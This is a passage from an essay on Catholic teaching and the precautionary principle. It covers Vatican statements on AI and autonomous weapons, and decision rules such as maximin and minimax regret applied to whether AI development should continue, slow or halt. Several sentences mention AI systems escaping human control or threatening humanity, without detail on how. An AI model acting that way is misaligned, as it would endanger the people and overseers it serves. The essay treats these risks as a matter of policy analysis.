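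In 2002 the Zambian government refused several thousand tonnes of American grain, citing the precautionary principle and the risks of GM food. Bobbert says the refusal exposed about three million people to the risk of starvation. Jesuits were involved in the dispute. In GMWatch's *GM industry has hijacked Pontifical Academy*, a former adviser to the US bishops recalls that Colin Powell, then the US Secretary of State, met with little sympathy when he asked the Vatican to silence two of them.

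Reversing the burden of proof without comparing alternatives could justify Zambia's refusal. The donors would have had to show conclusively that the grain was harmless, which nobody could do before people went hungry. Under paragraph 469, Zambia would have had to weigh the risks of the grain against the risks of refusing it and consider other options, such as milling the grain so that farmers couldn't plant it. Milling would have addressed the fear that GM maize might spread through local fields, but not worries about eating it. Francis's own rule would not clearly have supported the refusal either, because it requires objective information that points to serious and irreversible damage.

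### Catholic critics and defenders

Critics of the Church's environmental teaching often accept its aims but reject its methods. First Things' *What Catholics Should Think About Climate* agrees that Christians have a duty to reduce climate risks and that the poor are most exposed to them, but criticizes official Catholic statements for neglecting costs, economic growth and the ways technology can help poor people. This criticism of paragraph 186 is reasonable, since the people Francis wants to protect from a dangerous project may also be the ones who need it most. It applies less to paragraph 469, which requires authorities to compare risks and benefits.

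The journal *The New Atlantis* makes a related objection to *Laudato si'*, that even drastic cuts in emissions would take decades to affect global temperatures and so won't help people suffering from droughts and floods now. This is a fair point about priorities, but it isn't an argument against precaution in general. Precautions are meant to prevent later harm, and a government can send food to drought victims while cutting emissions.

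More radical critics think that uncertainty gives people as much reason for hope as for fear, so they see nothing especially rational about putting safety first. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar accept that people sometimes have good reasons to take great risks, as heroes do, but reply that imposing a risk on others without their consent is different. They cite two philosophers who compare this to playing Russian roulette with a gun at another person's head, which the two consider wrong even if the chance of killing is one in many millions. The comparison can't hold for every risk that small, since driving also puts others at risk and is generally accepted. But it explains better than the condition Francis sets for precaution why precaution is a duty and not just a preference, and it fits his concern for people who can't defend themselves.

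Bobbert is the fullest Catholic defender of the principle, and she argues from history and general ethics, without relying on Church documents. That makes her case available to people of any religion or none. She adapts five conditions for a good precaution from her work on medical treatment:

1. The measure is likely to work.
2. Those deciding have weighed the advantages and disadvantages of acting and of not acting, and the measure does no more harm than leaving things alone.
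3. The measure is proportionate to the level of protection they want.
4. They have settled who will carry it out and who will pay.
5. Someone keeps checking whether it works and what else it does.

Zambia's refusal fails the second condition if, as Bobbert believes, it put millions at risk of starvation to avoid a danger that nobody could assess well. She treats it as an example of a common error, in which people overestimate an abstract risk compared with a more probable and concrete one. She adds that people also misjudge risks by reacting more strongly to sudden dangers than to slow ones and to local dangers than to distant ones, and that many can't tell a risk of one in a million from one in 20 million. So she trusts neither fear nor its absence as a guide to what needs precaution.

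Her version still depends on likelihood. She says that governments with limited budgets may have to put off dealing with very unlikely dangers, and should give priority to measures that achieve a lot with little effort or can fairly reliably prevent a worst case. Rough comparisons would be enough for much of this, but they would not help a government choose between an expensive precaution against an AI catastrophe and an equally expensive one against a pandemic if experts disagreed about which was more likely.

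Bobbert admits that people will go on arguing about how much knowledge is enough to require precaution. To judge the evidence, she suggests asking scientists from neighbouring fields to review it, since they can understand the research but their careers don't depend on it. The theologian Lars Ostnor did this in Oslo for embryonic stem cell research by inviting molecular biologists who worked on other subjects. The town could likewise ask tunnel engineers, who know about limestone but don't earn their living from dams, to read both geologists' reports.

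## What the Vatican has said about AI and autonomous weapons

Vatican officials have made one precise demand about AI, which is that governments stop developing and using weapons that can find and kill people without human control. This demand comes mostly from speeches by the Holy See's diplomats at the United Nations. The Vatican's advice about AI in general is much less specific and comes mainly from *Antiqua et nova*, the doctrinal note of January 2025, and Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* of May 2026.

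### Existential risk in *Antiqua et nova*

Pope Francis approved *Antiqua et Nova* on 14 January 2025. The document comes from two Vatican departments, or dicasteries, one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education. Its 117 paragraphs cover subjects as different as schools, deepfakes and the water that AI hardware consumes.

*Antiqua et Nova* discusses "existential risk" in paragraph 101, in its section on war, just after condemning weapons that identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. It argues that machines that kill precisely are only "a small step" from machines that can destroy on a large scale, and that some AI researchers therefore fear the technology could act in ways that threaten whole regions or even humanity itself. It says this danger "demands serious attention" and connects it with the Church's older fears about weapons that kill great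 numbers of civilians. It also repeats the call of the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's bishops in the 1960s, to consider war "with an entirely new attitude".

Autonomous weapons are an odd starting point for an argument about this danger. People concerned about misalignment worry mainly about general-purpose systems whose goals nobody can reliably specify. Such a system could be dangerous even if its makers built it to run a laboratory or write software, and a treaty against autonomous weapons would not address that risk.

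In paragraph 102, the dicasteries rank the "theoretical risks" of AI below its misuse by malicious people, which they call the more immediate and pressing concern. They write that AI, like any tool, extends human power, and that although its future capabilities are unpredictable, history gives clear warnings about what people do with power. Aquinas would recognise this as an argument from memory, the part of prudence that relies on past experience. It is a good reason to take misuse seriously, but a poor one for ranking loss of control lower, because a danger that has never happened has no history even if it is real. "More immediate" also describes how soon the harm might come rather than how large it would be.

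The comparison with a tool also fits badly with paragraph 3, where the dicasteries describe AI as designed to learn, make certain choices autonomously, and find solutions its programmers did not foresee, none of which a hammer can do. If a system may do things that nobody foresaw, it can be dangerous even when its owner means well.

The dicasteries insist that AI can perform tasks but can't think, and that it lacks the bodily experience through which human intelligence grows. This doesn't mean AI could never threaten humanity, since the ox in Exodus killed a man without understanding murder.

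The dicasteries note that many researchers hope to build artificial general intelligence, a single system that could do any task within human intelligence, and that some expect a "superintelligence" beyond it. They mention fears that such systems could one day "eclipse the human person". But when they return to the subject near the end, they discuss at length the danger of idolatry. People may look to AI for meaning, treat it as something greater than themselves, and end up enslaved to their own work. This objection doesn't depend on probabilities, because worshipping a machine would be wrong even if the machine were perfectly safe. For the same reason, it doesn't help decide whether a particular machine is safe, and it will persuade few people who don't believe in God.

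*Antiqua et Nova* also warns, in paragraph 112, of a "digital reductionism" in which people set aside whatever they can't quantify and then forget it. This bears on expected-value reasoning, but a defender of expected value could accept the warning and reply that deaths, at least, are easy to count. For an AI catastrophe we lack the probability, which is a different problem from forgetting what can't be quantified.

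### Responding early or responding late

*Antiqua et nova* accepts in paragraph 110 that the effects of AI's various uses may not be predictable from the start. It calls for "appropriate responses" as those uses and their social effects become clearer, with everyone from individual users and families to governments and international organisations responding at the proper level. This follows the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which holds that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do well. Francis was stricter about similar uncertainty in *Laudato si'*, where he put the burden of proof on those who propose a project that may do serious and irreversible damage.

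This method is sensible for most uses of AI. If pupils stop learning to write because a chatbot does their essays, teachers will notice within a year or two and can set different work without waiting for a law. But the method relies on people seeing the harm, surviving it and correcting it, so it can't work for extinction and would work badly for any other harm that people can't reverse.

The dicasteries are stricter about AI in weapons. In paragraph 103 they call on people to oppose any use of technology that "inherently" endangers human life or dignity, and they want the strictest ethical scrutiny for AI in armaments. The word "inherently" limits the first demand considerably, because an autonomous weapon threatens life by design, while a general-purpose model does so only if something goes wrong. A company that releases such a model could therefore argue that paragraph 103 doesn't apply,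 and that under paragraph 110 society should respond once the effects are known.

Nine months before Francis approved the note, the Holy See's diplomats had taken a more precautionary line. Their *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024) told the UN Disarmament Commission that states should cooperate to regulate emerging technologies "in a preventative manner". It cited Francis's message for that year's World Day of Peace and repeated his criticism of the "technocratic paradigm", the belief that all technological progress is legitimate and good in itself. Governments that regulate preventively act before the effects are clear, as an unprecedented danger requires. The speech gave them no test for deciding which technologies need preventive regulation.

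### The campaign for a moratorium on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapon systems, or "killer robots", select and attack targets without direct human intervention. The Holy See objected to them before the current AI boom. In 2021, amid reports of swarms of "kamikaze" mini-drones, its ambassador in Geneva argued that nobody can program human moral judgment into a machine, according to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* (2024).

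In September 2023, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, in effect the Vatican's foreign minister, asked world leaders at the UN to start talks on a legally binding pact on autonomous weapons and to observe a moratorium until the talks were over (The Star, *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules*, 2023). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already urged countries to agree on a prohibition by 2026.

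In 2024, Francis himself asked the G7 leaders to reconsider developing these weapons and to ban their use. That August, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero told government experts in Geneva that the moratorium should be immediate and should cover development as well as use. According to the National Catholic Register, he was distressed that battlefields were becoming "testing grounds" for increasingly sophisticated weapons. His complaint raises a difficulty in applying the reversed burden of proof to weapons. A manufacturer might be able to show that an autonomous weapon behaves well in war only by using it in a war, which would put people nearby at risk.

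The Holy See (2025) told UN member states on 17 October that autonomous weapons cross every legal, security, humanitarian and "above all, ethical boundary", and urged them to agree on a treaty by 2026.

Monsignor Daniel Pacho renewed the request for an immediate moratorium in February 2026, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Crux (2026), a Catholic news site, quotes him as saying that diplomacy based on force was replacing dialogue, and that this had deprived the conference of its purpose, which is to negotiate disarmament treaties.

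The moratorium has the form of a precaution, since it would start at once, before anyone had settled how much harm the weapons would do. It would also be temporary, and paragraph 469 of the Compendium likewise treats decisions under uncertainty as provisional. But the diplomats don't expect new evidence to change their minds about autonomous weapons. They want the moratorium to stay in place until a treaty permanently bans them.

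### Uncertain harm and the decision to kill

Some of the Holy See's arguments against these weapons depend on predictions about their effects. Pacho warned that they dangerously lower the threshold for conflict. The dicasteries fear an arms race, and say that remote-controlled weapons have already made people less aware of the devastation those weapons cause. A general might dispute these predictions, arguing that a robot army would deter attacks, or that machines, which feel neither fear nor a desire for revenge, would commit fewer atrocities than soldiers.

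Other arguments don't depend on predictions. Francis held that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being", and the dicasteries quote him. Holy See diplomats told the Security Council on 25 September that technology which replaces human judgment in matters of life and death crosses "inviolable boundaries" (Holy See 2025). If they are right, handing the decision to a machine is wrong however few people the weapons would kill by mistake.

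| Argument against autonomous weapons | Does it need an estimate of harm? | Would a more accurate weapon answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| They make governments readier to go to war | Yes | No, and it might make matters worse |
| They start an arms race | Yes | No |
| They can't comply with the laws of war | Yes, of how often they would break them | Perhaps |
| They remove the burden of responsibility for killing | No | No |
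| A machine must never choose to kill a person | No | No |

Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint mistakenly fire on five cars carrying only civilians for every thousand cars that approach, and a machine in their place would do so once. If each mistake kills one person, the machine would save four lives per thousand cars. Someone who compares expected deaths would install it, but the Holy See would not, because its prohibition comes before any weighing of outcomes. Aquinas's rule that robbing people to give alms is never good counsel is similar in this respect.

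If following a principle means four more people die, it needs a good defence. The diplomats' main defence is that someone must be responsible for a killing. The Holy See argued in April 2024 that autonomous weapons can never be morally responsible subjects, so when one kills, the killer can't answer for it. A critic can reply that the commander who switched it on can. When a landmine kills a farmer, we still hold people responsible, even though we don't blame the mine. This reply works if the commander can foresee what the weapon will do, but it is less convincing for a weapon that learns and adapts, because the commander may honestly say that he never expected it to fire on that car.

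The dicasteries suggest another defence when they discuss algorithms that score people on their past behaviour. They say we can't allow algorithms to exclude compassion, mercy and forgiveness. A soldier who is entitled to fire may hold back because the man in front of him looks about sixteen. A programmer could tell a machine to spare anyone who looks under eighteen, but the machine would then be applying one more rule. Religious and secular people can both take either side on whether mercy requires more than a well-chosen rule.

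At the checkpoint, the army may not have to choose between the principle and the four lives. It could keep the soldiers and use the machine to warn them when a car probably carries a family. If the soldiers heeded the warnings, most of the four would live, and a human would still make every decision to fire. This won't work when there is no time for a human to decide, as when a ship has seconds to stop an incoming missile. But in that case the machine shoots at a missile, and the diplomats object to machines that decide to kill people.

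The rule against machines that choose to kill doesn't extend to AI catastrophe, because it forbids people to give a machine the decision to kill. A company that trains a general-purpose model doesn't give it that decision, even if the model later does something that kills people. Anyone who objects to the training has to argue that the danger is serious enough to make it wrong, and that kind of argument is uncertain.

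### AI in nuclear command

The Holy See's speech to the UN Security Council described a new arms race in which states build AI into their armed forces, including space assets and missile defences. It feared "an unprecedented level of uncertainty" because of the possibility of miscalculation. It said that AI in nuclear command and control brings "new unknown risks" beyond those of nuclear deterrence, which it already considered fragile and morally troubling.

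The ban on machines that decide to kill clearly covers a computer that can launch missiles by itself, but it is unclear whether it covers one that only gives advice. Suppose an AI system sorts a country's satellite data and reports, with high confidence, that five missiles are on their way, and the president has ten minutes to respond. The president makes the decision, so no machine has chosen to kill anyone, but the system's report is the only evidence the president has. If the system has misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket exhaust, keeping a human in charge may not save anyone.

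Here the Holy See had to argue from uncertain harm, and it did so without using probabilities. An appeal to "unknown risks" would be weak by itself, because every new technology brings some. The danger of miscalculation is more credible because the weapons exist, leaders have only minutes to decide, and the steps from a false alarm to a war are easy to follow.

The Holy See asked for an immediate moratorium on autonomous weapons and a binding treaty. It made no separate request about AI in nuclear command, only a general call for a "human-centered approach" and close attention from the Council. So it demanded a halt where it could appeal to a fixed boundary, and asked for much less where its main argument was uncertainty, although an accidental nuclear war would kill far more people than any swarm of drones. This may be because the Holy See already wants nuclear weapons abolished, which would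 deal with the AI problem too. But abolition could take decades, and a ban on using AI to assess nuclear attacks could come sooner.

In early 2025, the Vatican expressed fear of existential risk from nuclear weapons in its own name, but treated the same fear about AI as a concern of experts that deserved attention. In a February speech to the Conference on Disarmament, Archbishop Gallagher expressed the Holy See's "deep concern" over the existential threat from nuclear weapons (Lubov, 2025, *Archbishop Gallagher*). A month earlier, the dicasteries had attributed the fear of existential risk from AI to "some AI researchers". The difference is understandable, since the effects of a nuclear warhead on a city are well known.

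### Leo XIV and "a slower pace"

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica humanitas* on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, as the Vatican pointed out when it released the text. The new encyclical is 42,000 words long, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, "Magnifica Humanitas"* (2026). *Rerum novarum* was Leo XIII's response to the Industrial Revolution and the misery of factory workers. The date invites a comparison between AI and industrialisation, which did a great deal of harm that governments and unions later reduced, so the comparison suits the risk of lost jobs better than the risk of extinction.

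Leo writes in paragraphs 4 and 98 that nobody can fully predict the effects of AI and that even the people who build these systems understand them poorly. Developers who understand their own system poorly can hardly demonstrate conclusively that it is safe, which they must do wherever the reversed burden of proof in *Laudato si'* applies.

Poor understanding isn't itself evidence of danger, however. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain, and they had good reason to think it fairly safe because millions of people had taken it. A model more capable than any before it has no such record, so its developers need some other reason to be confident that it is safe.

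In paragraph 14, Leo warns against both "naïve enthusiasms" and "unfounded fears". The Compendium gives similar advice to journalists who write about biotechnology. Leo's phrase leaves room for fears that have a foundation. A fear of AI that comes from a film is unfounded, but someone who can explain how a system might escape control, and who has read the best replies, has a foundation for their fear even though they may turn out to be wrong. Asking for a foundation is close to requiring a credible threat, but the distinction needs more work before two people would apply it in the same way.

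Paragraphs 106 and 107 bear most directly on decisions about AI development. In paragraph 106, Leo calls for prudence and, at times, for "a slower pace". In paragraph 107, he wants politics to be able to slow things down. The two belong together because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, while a government can slow all the companies under its law at once. Aquinas mildly preferred slow deliberation to haste, and Leo in effect extends that preference from individuals to an entire industry.

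An encyclical outranks a doctrinal note, so a Catholic official has good reason to give more weight to "a slower pace" in Leo's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* than to "appropriate responses" in the note *Antiqua et nova*.

Going slower helps if people use the time. It lets researchers test one model before the next arrives, and it lets a parliament understand what it is regulating. But if nobody learns how to control a dangerous system, a slower pace only postpones the day when someone builds it. Leo's advice is much milder than proposals to halt work on superintelligence. A government following it would still have to decide what evidence should make it slow down, by how much, and what would let it speed up again.

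In paragraph 110, Leo speaks of disarming AI. The Holy See's diplomats have been asking for this in the literal sense at the UN. Literal disarmament would not require anyone to slow the development of civilian models.

### Too restrictive, or too vague?

The United States government has moved in the opposite direction from the Vatican on weapons. Crux reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent all branches of the armed forces a new strategy for adopting AI faster. He wrote that they must "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy" into planning, tactics and experiments. Technology executives reluctant to help with autonomous weapons had begun to face threats of a backlash. Israel, China and Russia are reportedly investing heavily in such weapons too, according to the National Catholic Register.

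Governments that build these weapons have a serious argument against the moratorium. The countries most likely to obey it are those that care about the laws of war, so it might leave the most effective weapons with the least scrupulous armies. The Star noted in 2023 that some countries were worried about such a constraint. The problem is worse because compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone that needs a human operator might need only new software to work without one.

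The Holy See can partly answer the objection that a moratorium would put the countries that observe it at a disadvantage, since it asks for a treaty that binds all states, not for one country to disarm alone. But it wants the moratorium immediately, before any such treaty exists. Someone who thinks a machine must never choose to kill will accept the disadvantage, just as a decent army doesn't torture prisoners even if its enemy does. Someone who objects to the weapons only because of the harm they may cause has to ask whether more people would die if careful countries stopped and others didn't.

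The opposite complaint is that the demand is too vague to enforce. States have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. In one UN statement the Holy See backed a ban on systems that function "without human control or oversight", and elsewhere its diplomats ask for "meaningful" control. Suppose a computer proposes 200 targets an hour and an officer has 18 seconds to decide whether to approve each one. If he approves nearly all of them, the computer is in practice choosing whom to kill, but his government could still declare that a human controls every strike. A treaty would have to specify how much time and information the officer must have and whether he must be given a real chance to refuse.

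Vagueness is a larger problem in the Vatican's teaching on AI in general than in its teaching on autonomous weapons. A minister deciding whether to license a powerful new model could quote "a slower pace" to justify refusing or "unfounded fears" to justify agreeing. Defenders of the encyclical can fairly say that a pope's task is to form consciences, not to draft regulations, but on autonomous weapons the Vatican did say what governments should stop, when, and what should replace the moratorium.

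## Turning precaution into a rule that needs no probabilities

A government minister deciding whether to license a powerful new AI model needs more specific guidance than advice to go slower. Philosophers and economists have tried to turn precaution into rules that work even when nobody can say how likely a disaster is. The most exact rules come from decision theory, while others leave more to judgment and are closer to Church teaching.

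### Maximin and the worst case

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which you choose between two gambles. In the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Getting shot is the worst outcome, so under maximin you choose the second gamble. The rule requires only a ranking of the outcomes, so you don't need to know how likely each one is or how much worse getting shot is than getting a slap.

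Maximin gives absurd results as a rule for every decision. Sunstein imagines a technology that might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year and at worst would lose $10 million. A government that followed maximin would ban it, even if it could easily afford the loss. He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser disasters, some of them 90% likely. Under maximin, it might spend so much on eliminating one possible catastrophe that it had nothing left for the disasters that would probably happen.

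Economists often make a weaker objection, that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely averse to risk. Such people would accept near-certain misery to avoid one chance in a million of something slightly worse. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes people know the probabilities. Someone who can't tell whether the chance of the worst case is one in a million or six in ten isn't knowingly making that trade. People can also pay extra attention to the worst case without ignoring the others, and Lara Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) includes arguments for views of this kind.

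### Gardiner's four conditions

Gardiner himself would use maximin only in special cases. He took three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and added a requirement that the threat be realistic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the four:

1. People can't know the probabilities of the outcomes, or have only very insecure estimates of them.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
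3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. A homeowner pays a premium she will hardly miss so that a fire can't ruin her. He thinks climate change meets the conditions too, because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees, because he expects rapid cuts to raise energy prices, and so increase unemployment and poverty, and he doesn't see how a government could care little about that.

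The philosopher of science Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and sacrifices almost nothing, rules that conflict in other cases all support taking it. Such cases therefore give little guidance about what to do when precautions require large sacrifices. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes a different criticism, that a handful of safety practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does.

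Steel is right about the hard cases, but the conditions are useful as a list of what a minister would have to establish before deciding by worst cases alone. For AI, the second condition is the doubtful one, because a father whose daughter has an incurable disease cares a great deal about what faster progress might bring. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition instead as the claim that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. On that reading, the father can long for a cure and still agree that it would not make up for everyone's death.

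### Minimax regret

To apply *minimax regret*, people work out how far each option falls short of the best available result in each scenario, then choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Hansson, the philosopher who named the tuxedo fallacy, gives the example of a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. The authorities could treat it with iron acetate, which would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Scientists have three theories: the treatment will save the lake, the lake will recover by itself, or it will die whatever anyone does. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5.

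The worst possible result is to treat the lake and lose it anyway, which scores −17, so under maximin the authorities do nothing. Under minimax regret they treat it, because treating it to no effect would leave them 5 points worse off than they could have been, while failing to treat a lake they could have saved would leave them 7 points worse off.

Hansson thinks maximin is the more precautionary rule here because it avoids the worst result. But under maximin the authorities act as if the most hopeless theory were true, so they don't try to save a lake they might have saved. Two economists, Chisholm and Clarke, prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people give up. They also recommend precautions that do some good even if the danger never arrives. For AI, better computer security would be one such precaution, since it also keeps out human thieves.

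The drawback of minimax regret is that it requires numbers. If the harm to animals were −8 instead of −5, authorities following the rule would leave the lake alone, and it is hard to see how anyone could show which figure was right.

### Reasonable measures and cautious people

The philosopher Resnik offers a looser principle, that people should take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls a measure reasonable if it is effective, proportionate to the threat, realistic, cost-effective and consistent with how people treat other threats. He doesn't mean this as a complete list, and he thinks what is reasonable depends on the situation.

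The philosopher Per Sandin reduces precaution to a virtue, arguing that people should do all and only what a cautious person would do in the circumstances. He thinks we can often tell what that is, because even a new danger resembles others that governments have handled badly, and those failures show what a cautious person would have avoided. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article calls the proposal incomplete because Sandin doesn't say which circumstances call for caution. Aquinas counts caution as only one of eight parts of prudence, and he would probably also object that someone who had caution without foresight or shrewdness might guard carefully against the wrong thing.

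Gardiner's principle fits *Laudato si'* best. Like Gardiner, Francis singles out grave dangers supported by some evidence, and he doesn't let ordinary benefits excuse them. Francis is stricter in that he never asks whether people care much about what they would give up, but he is more flexible in that he lets a project go ahead if its supporters change it enough or prove it safe.

Resnik's principle fits the Compendium better because both call for proportionate measures and consistency with how people handle other risks, and both leave the final comparison to judgment. Among the formal rules, minimax regret comes closest to the Compendium because it counts the losses from doing nothing as well as the losses from acting. But it is still a rule to apply, and the Pontifical Council explicitly did not want one.

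### Continue, slow or halt?

Suppose a government must decide whether to let rapid AI development continue, slow it, or halt it. The scores in this table are invented only to show how the rules work.

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | A careless rival proceeds anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | −1,000 | −600 |
| Slow | 70 | −50 | −700 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | −900 |

In the last column, the danger comes from a foreign rival that builds AI carelessly whatever the government does. Every option then ends badly, but a country with its own advanced AI can limit the damage.

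Suppose at first that nobody has thought of the rival. The worst result of continuing is −1,000, the worst result of slowing is −50, and halting always scores 0, so a government that follows maximin halts.

Under minimax regret, it slows. If AI is safe, the best possible score is 100, so slowing falls 30 short and halting falls 100 short. If AI is dangerous, the best possible score is 0, so continuing falls 1,000 short and slowing falls 50 short. Slowing therefore has the smallest maximum shortfall, at 50, compared with 100 for halting and 1,000 for continuing.

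Expected value depends on the probability *p* that AI is dangerous:

- Continuing: 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*
- Slowing: 70(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 70 − 120*p*
- Halting: 0

Continuing is best if *p* is below 30/980, or about 3%. Slowing is best from there up to 70/120, or about 58%, and halting is best above that. The answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers vary enough to support all three policies. But a government that could establish only that the chance was between 5% and 50% would still know that slowing had the highest expected value.

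Gardiner's conditions help explain why maximin seems too strict here. They give good grounds for rejecting the option of continuing, which could end at −1,000. The grounds for preferring a halt to slowing are much weaker, because many people could accept slowing's worst case of −50.

Suppose someone in the ministry points out the danger from the rival. The worst result is still −1,000 for continuing, but it is now −700 for slowing and −900 for halting, so under maximin the government slows, even though nobody has learned anything new about how dangerous its own AI is. Minimax regret still favours slowing, whose largest shortfall is now 100, compared with 300 for halting. Gardiner's principle no longer applies, because the best guaranteed minimum is −700, which is hardly acceptable.

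Someone else could suggest an epidemic that only advanced AI could stop in time. Suppose that continuing would then score −100, slowing −1,050 and halting −1,200. Continuing now has the least bad worst case, at −1,000, so under maximin the government continues. Its choice has changed from halting to slowing to continuing without anyone saying how likely any scenario is. Minimax regret still narrowly favours slowing, whose largest shortfall is 950, compared with 1,000 for continuing.

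Under maximin, the decision therefore depends heavily on which scenarios are listed. A far-fetched scenario has little effect on an expected value if its probability is low enough to offset its severity, but under maximin it can determine the decision just by being listed. The legal scholar Daniel Farber considers scenario analysis an important tool for catastrophes such as runaway AI, whose likelihood is often impossible to quantify. Scenario analysis is important for such cases, but it gives the people who write the scenarios a great deal of power over the decision, so they need a good reason for each one they include or leave out.

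The choice also depends on which options are listed. Suppose we use only the first two columns and add a huge programme of shelters and defences, which scores −500 if AI is safe and 100 if it is dangerous. Under minimax regret the government would never choose this programme, because it falls 600 short of the best option if AI is safe. But it raises the best possible score in the dangerous scenario to 100. Slowing then falls 150 short in that scenario and halting only 100, so the government halts, which it would not do if the programme were not listed. This breaks a basic condition of rational choice, described by the philosopher Rush Stewart (2024) in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when other options are removed.

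### Does precaution forbid every option?

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that strong versions of the principle lead to paralysis because they forbid every option, including doing nothing, which carries risks too. Strong versions require regulation even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He finds weak versions sensible, including the Rio Declaration's.

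A country that gives up nuclear power to avoid an accident may burn coal instead, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. In 2001 the US government was considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water. In the worst case, more than a hundred people a year might have been dying from arsenic under the existing limit. But the stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as five lives. Sunstein adds that spending on this scale can itself harm people's health.

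He thinks people fail to notice the problem because they see only some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value gains of the same size, they trust nature too much, and they think most about dangers that come easily to mind. Both sides of the AI debate can make this mistake. A campaigner may think only of the people a runaway system would kill, while an executive may think only of the patients who would die waiting for a cure.

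Counting only credible threats removes many of the risks that make the strong principle paralysing, as long as people apply the same standard to the risks of acting and of not acting. But Steel shows that this isn't enough, because whatever the standard of evidence, the harm done by a precaution may meet it too. The principle then forbids the precaution it has just required. If coal replaces nuclear power as a precaution, for example, deaths from coal smoke are at least as well documented as deaths from nuclear accidents.

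Sandin has suggested judging a precaution only by the danger it is meant to prevent. On this view, surgeons who give antibiotics to prevent infection would not count the risk of breeding resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for leaving out a serious and plausible harm. This seems right, since Sandin's proposal would require the same neglect of side effects that Sunstein criticizes.

Others reply that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good, so the dangers of a project count for more than the benefits people lose without it. Riedener's argument about extinction relies on such a strict duty. Steel answers that a government acts when it regulates, so the same strict duty covers any harm the regulation causes. His answer works well when regulation itself does damage, as when coal replaces nuclear power, but it is less convincing when a government merely delays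 a benefit that nobody has yet.

Steel's own solution is proportionality, which he defines more exactly than most writers do. He builds each version of the precautionary principle from a type of harm, a standard of evidence, and a precaution to take when a threat meets both. He then requires *consistency*, which means that the version recommending a precaution must not also recommend against it, and *efficiency*, which means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would have people first decide how much safety they want, then adopt the least demanding standard of evidence that keeps the principle consistent.

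Steel argues that climate change could severely harm many millions of people, while an effective carbon tax would reduce the world's output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050. He counts only the warming as a catastrophe, so a principle that applies to catastrophes would recommend the tax without also ruling it out. A reviewer of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that Steel never explains what makes an outcome catastrophic, or how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. This is a real gap, but it matters less for human extinction, which would be a catastrophe on any definition.

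In the first two columns of the table, Steel's method favours slowing. If the principle applies to any credible threat of a result worse than −500, it rules out continuing but not slowing or halting. Of those two precautions, slowing sacrifices less if AI turns out to be safe, 30 points rather than 100. Once the rival is included, however, every option could end below −500. If the evidence about the rival is as good as the evidence about the government's own AI, no standard of evidence would justify acting on one danger and ignoring the other. The government would need a different precaution, such as an agreement that also bound the rival, or it would have to compare the disasters.

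The Compendium avoids paralysis more simply, by requiring people to compare all the alternatives, including inaction. Sunstein could hardly object, since he finds the European Commission's version of the principle generally quite sensible, and it also requires governments to weigh the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. He would also match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence legal controls.

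The alternatives should also include temporary measures. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that people should give extra value to reversible options when other options are irreversible and they may learn more later. Suppose the government could pause AI development, run tests that reliably showed whether it was safe, and then decide. Allowing for the delay, the pause might score 90 if AI is safe and 0 if it is dangerous. That is better than slowing in both cases and never worse than halting for good. But this advantage depends on having tests that work, and waiting can also have irreversible effects. Chisholm and Clarke give the example of greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for a century or more.

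By 2024 Sunstein thought strong protective measures were reasonable where the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he named AI as a possible example. He still warned that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary benefits, but he accepted that people may end up taking too many precautions in such cases.

### Is precaution incoherent?

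The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precaution contradicts other conditions that a reasonable person would accept. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) sets out the four conditions of Peterson's strongest proof. A "fatal" outcome here means any outcome bad enough to call for precaution.

- *Precaution*: if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, people should prefer the other, provided that neither chance is negligible.
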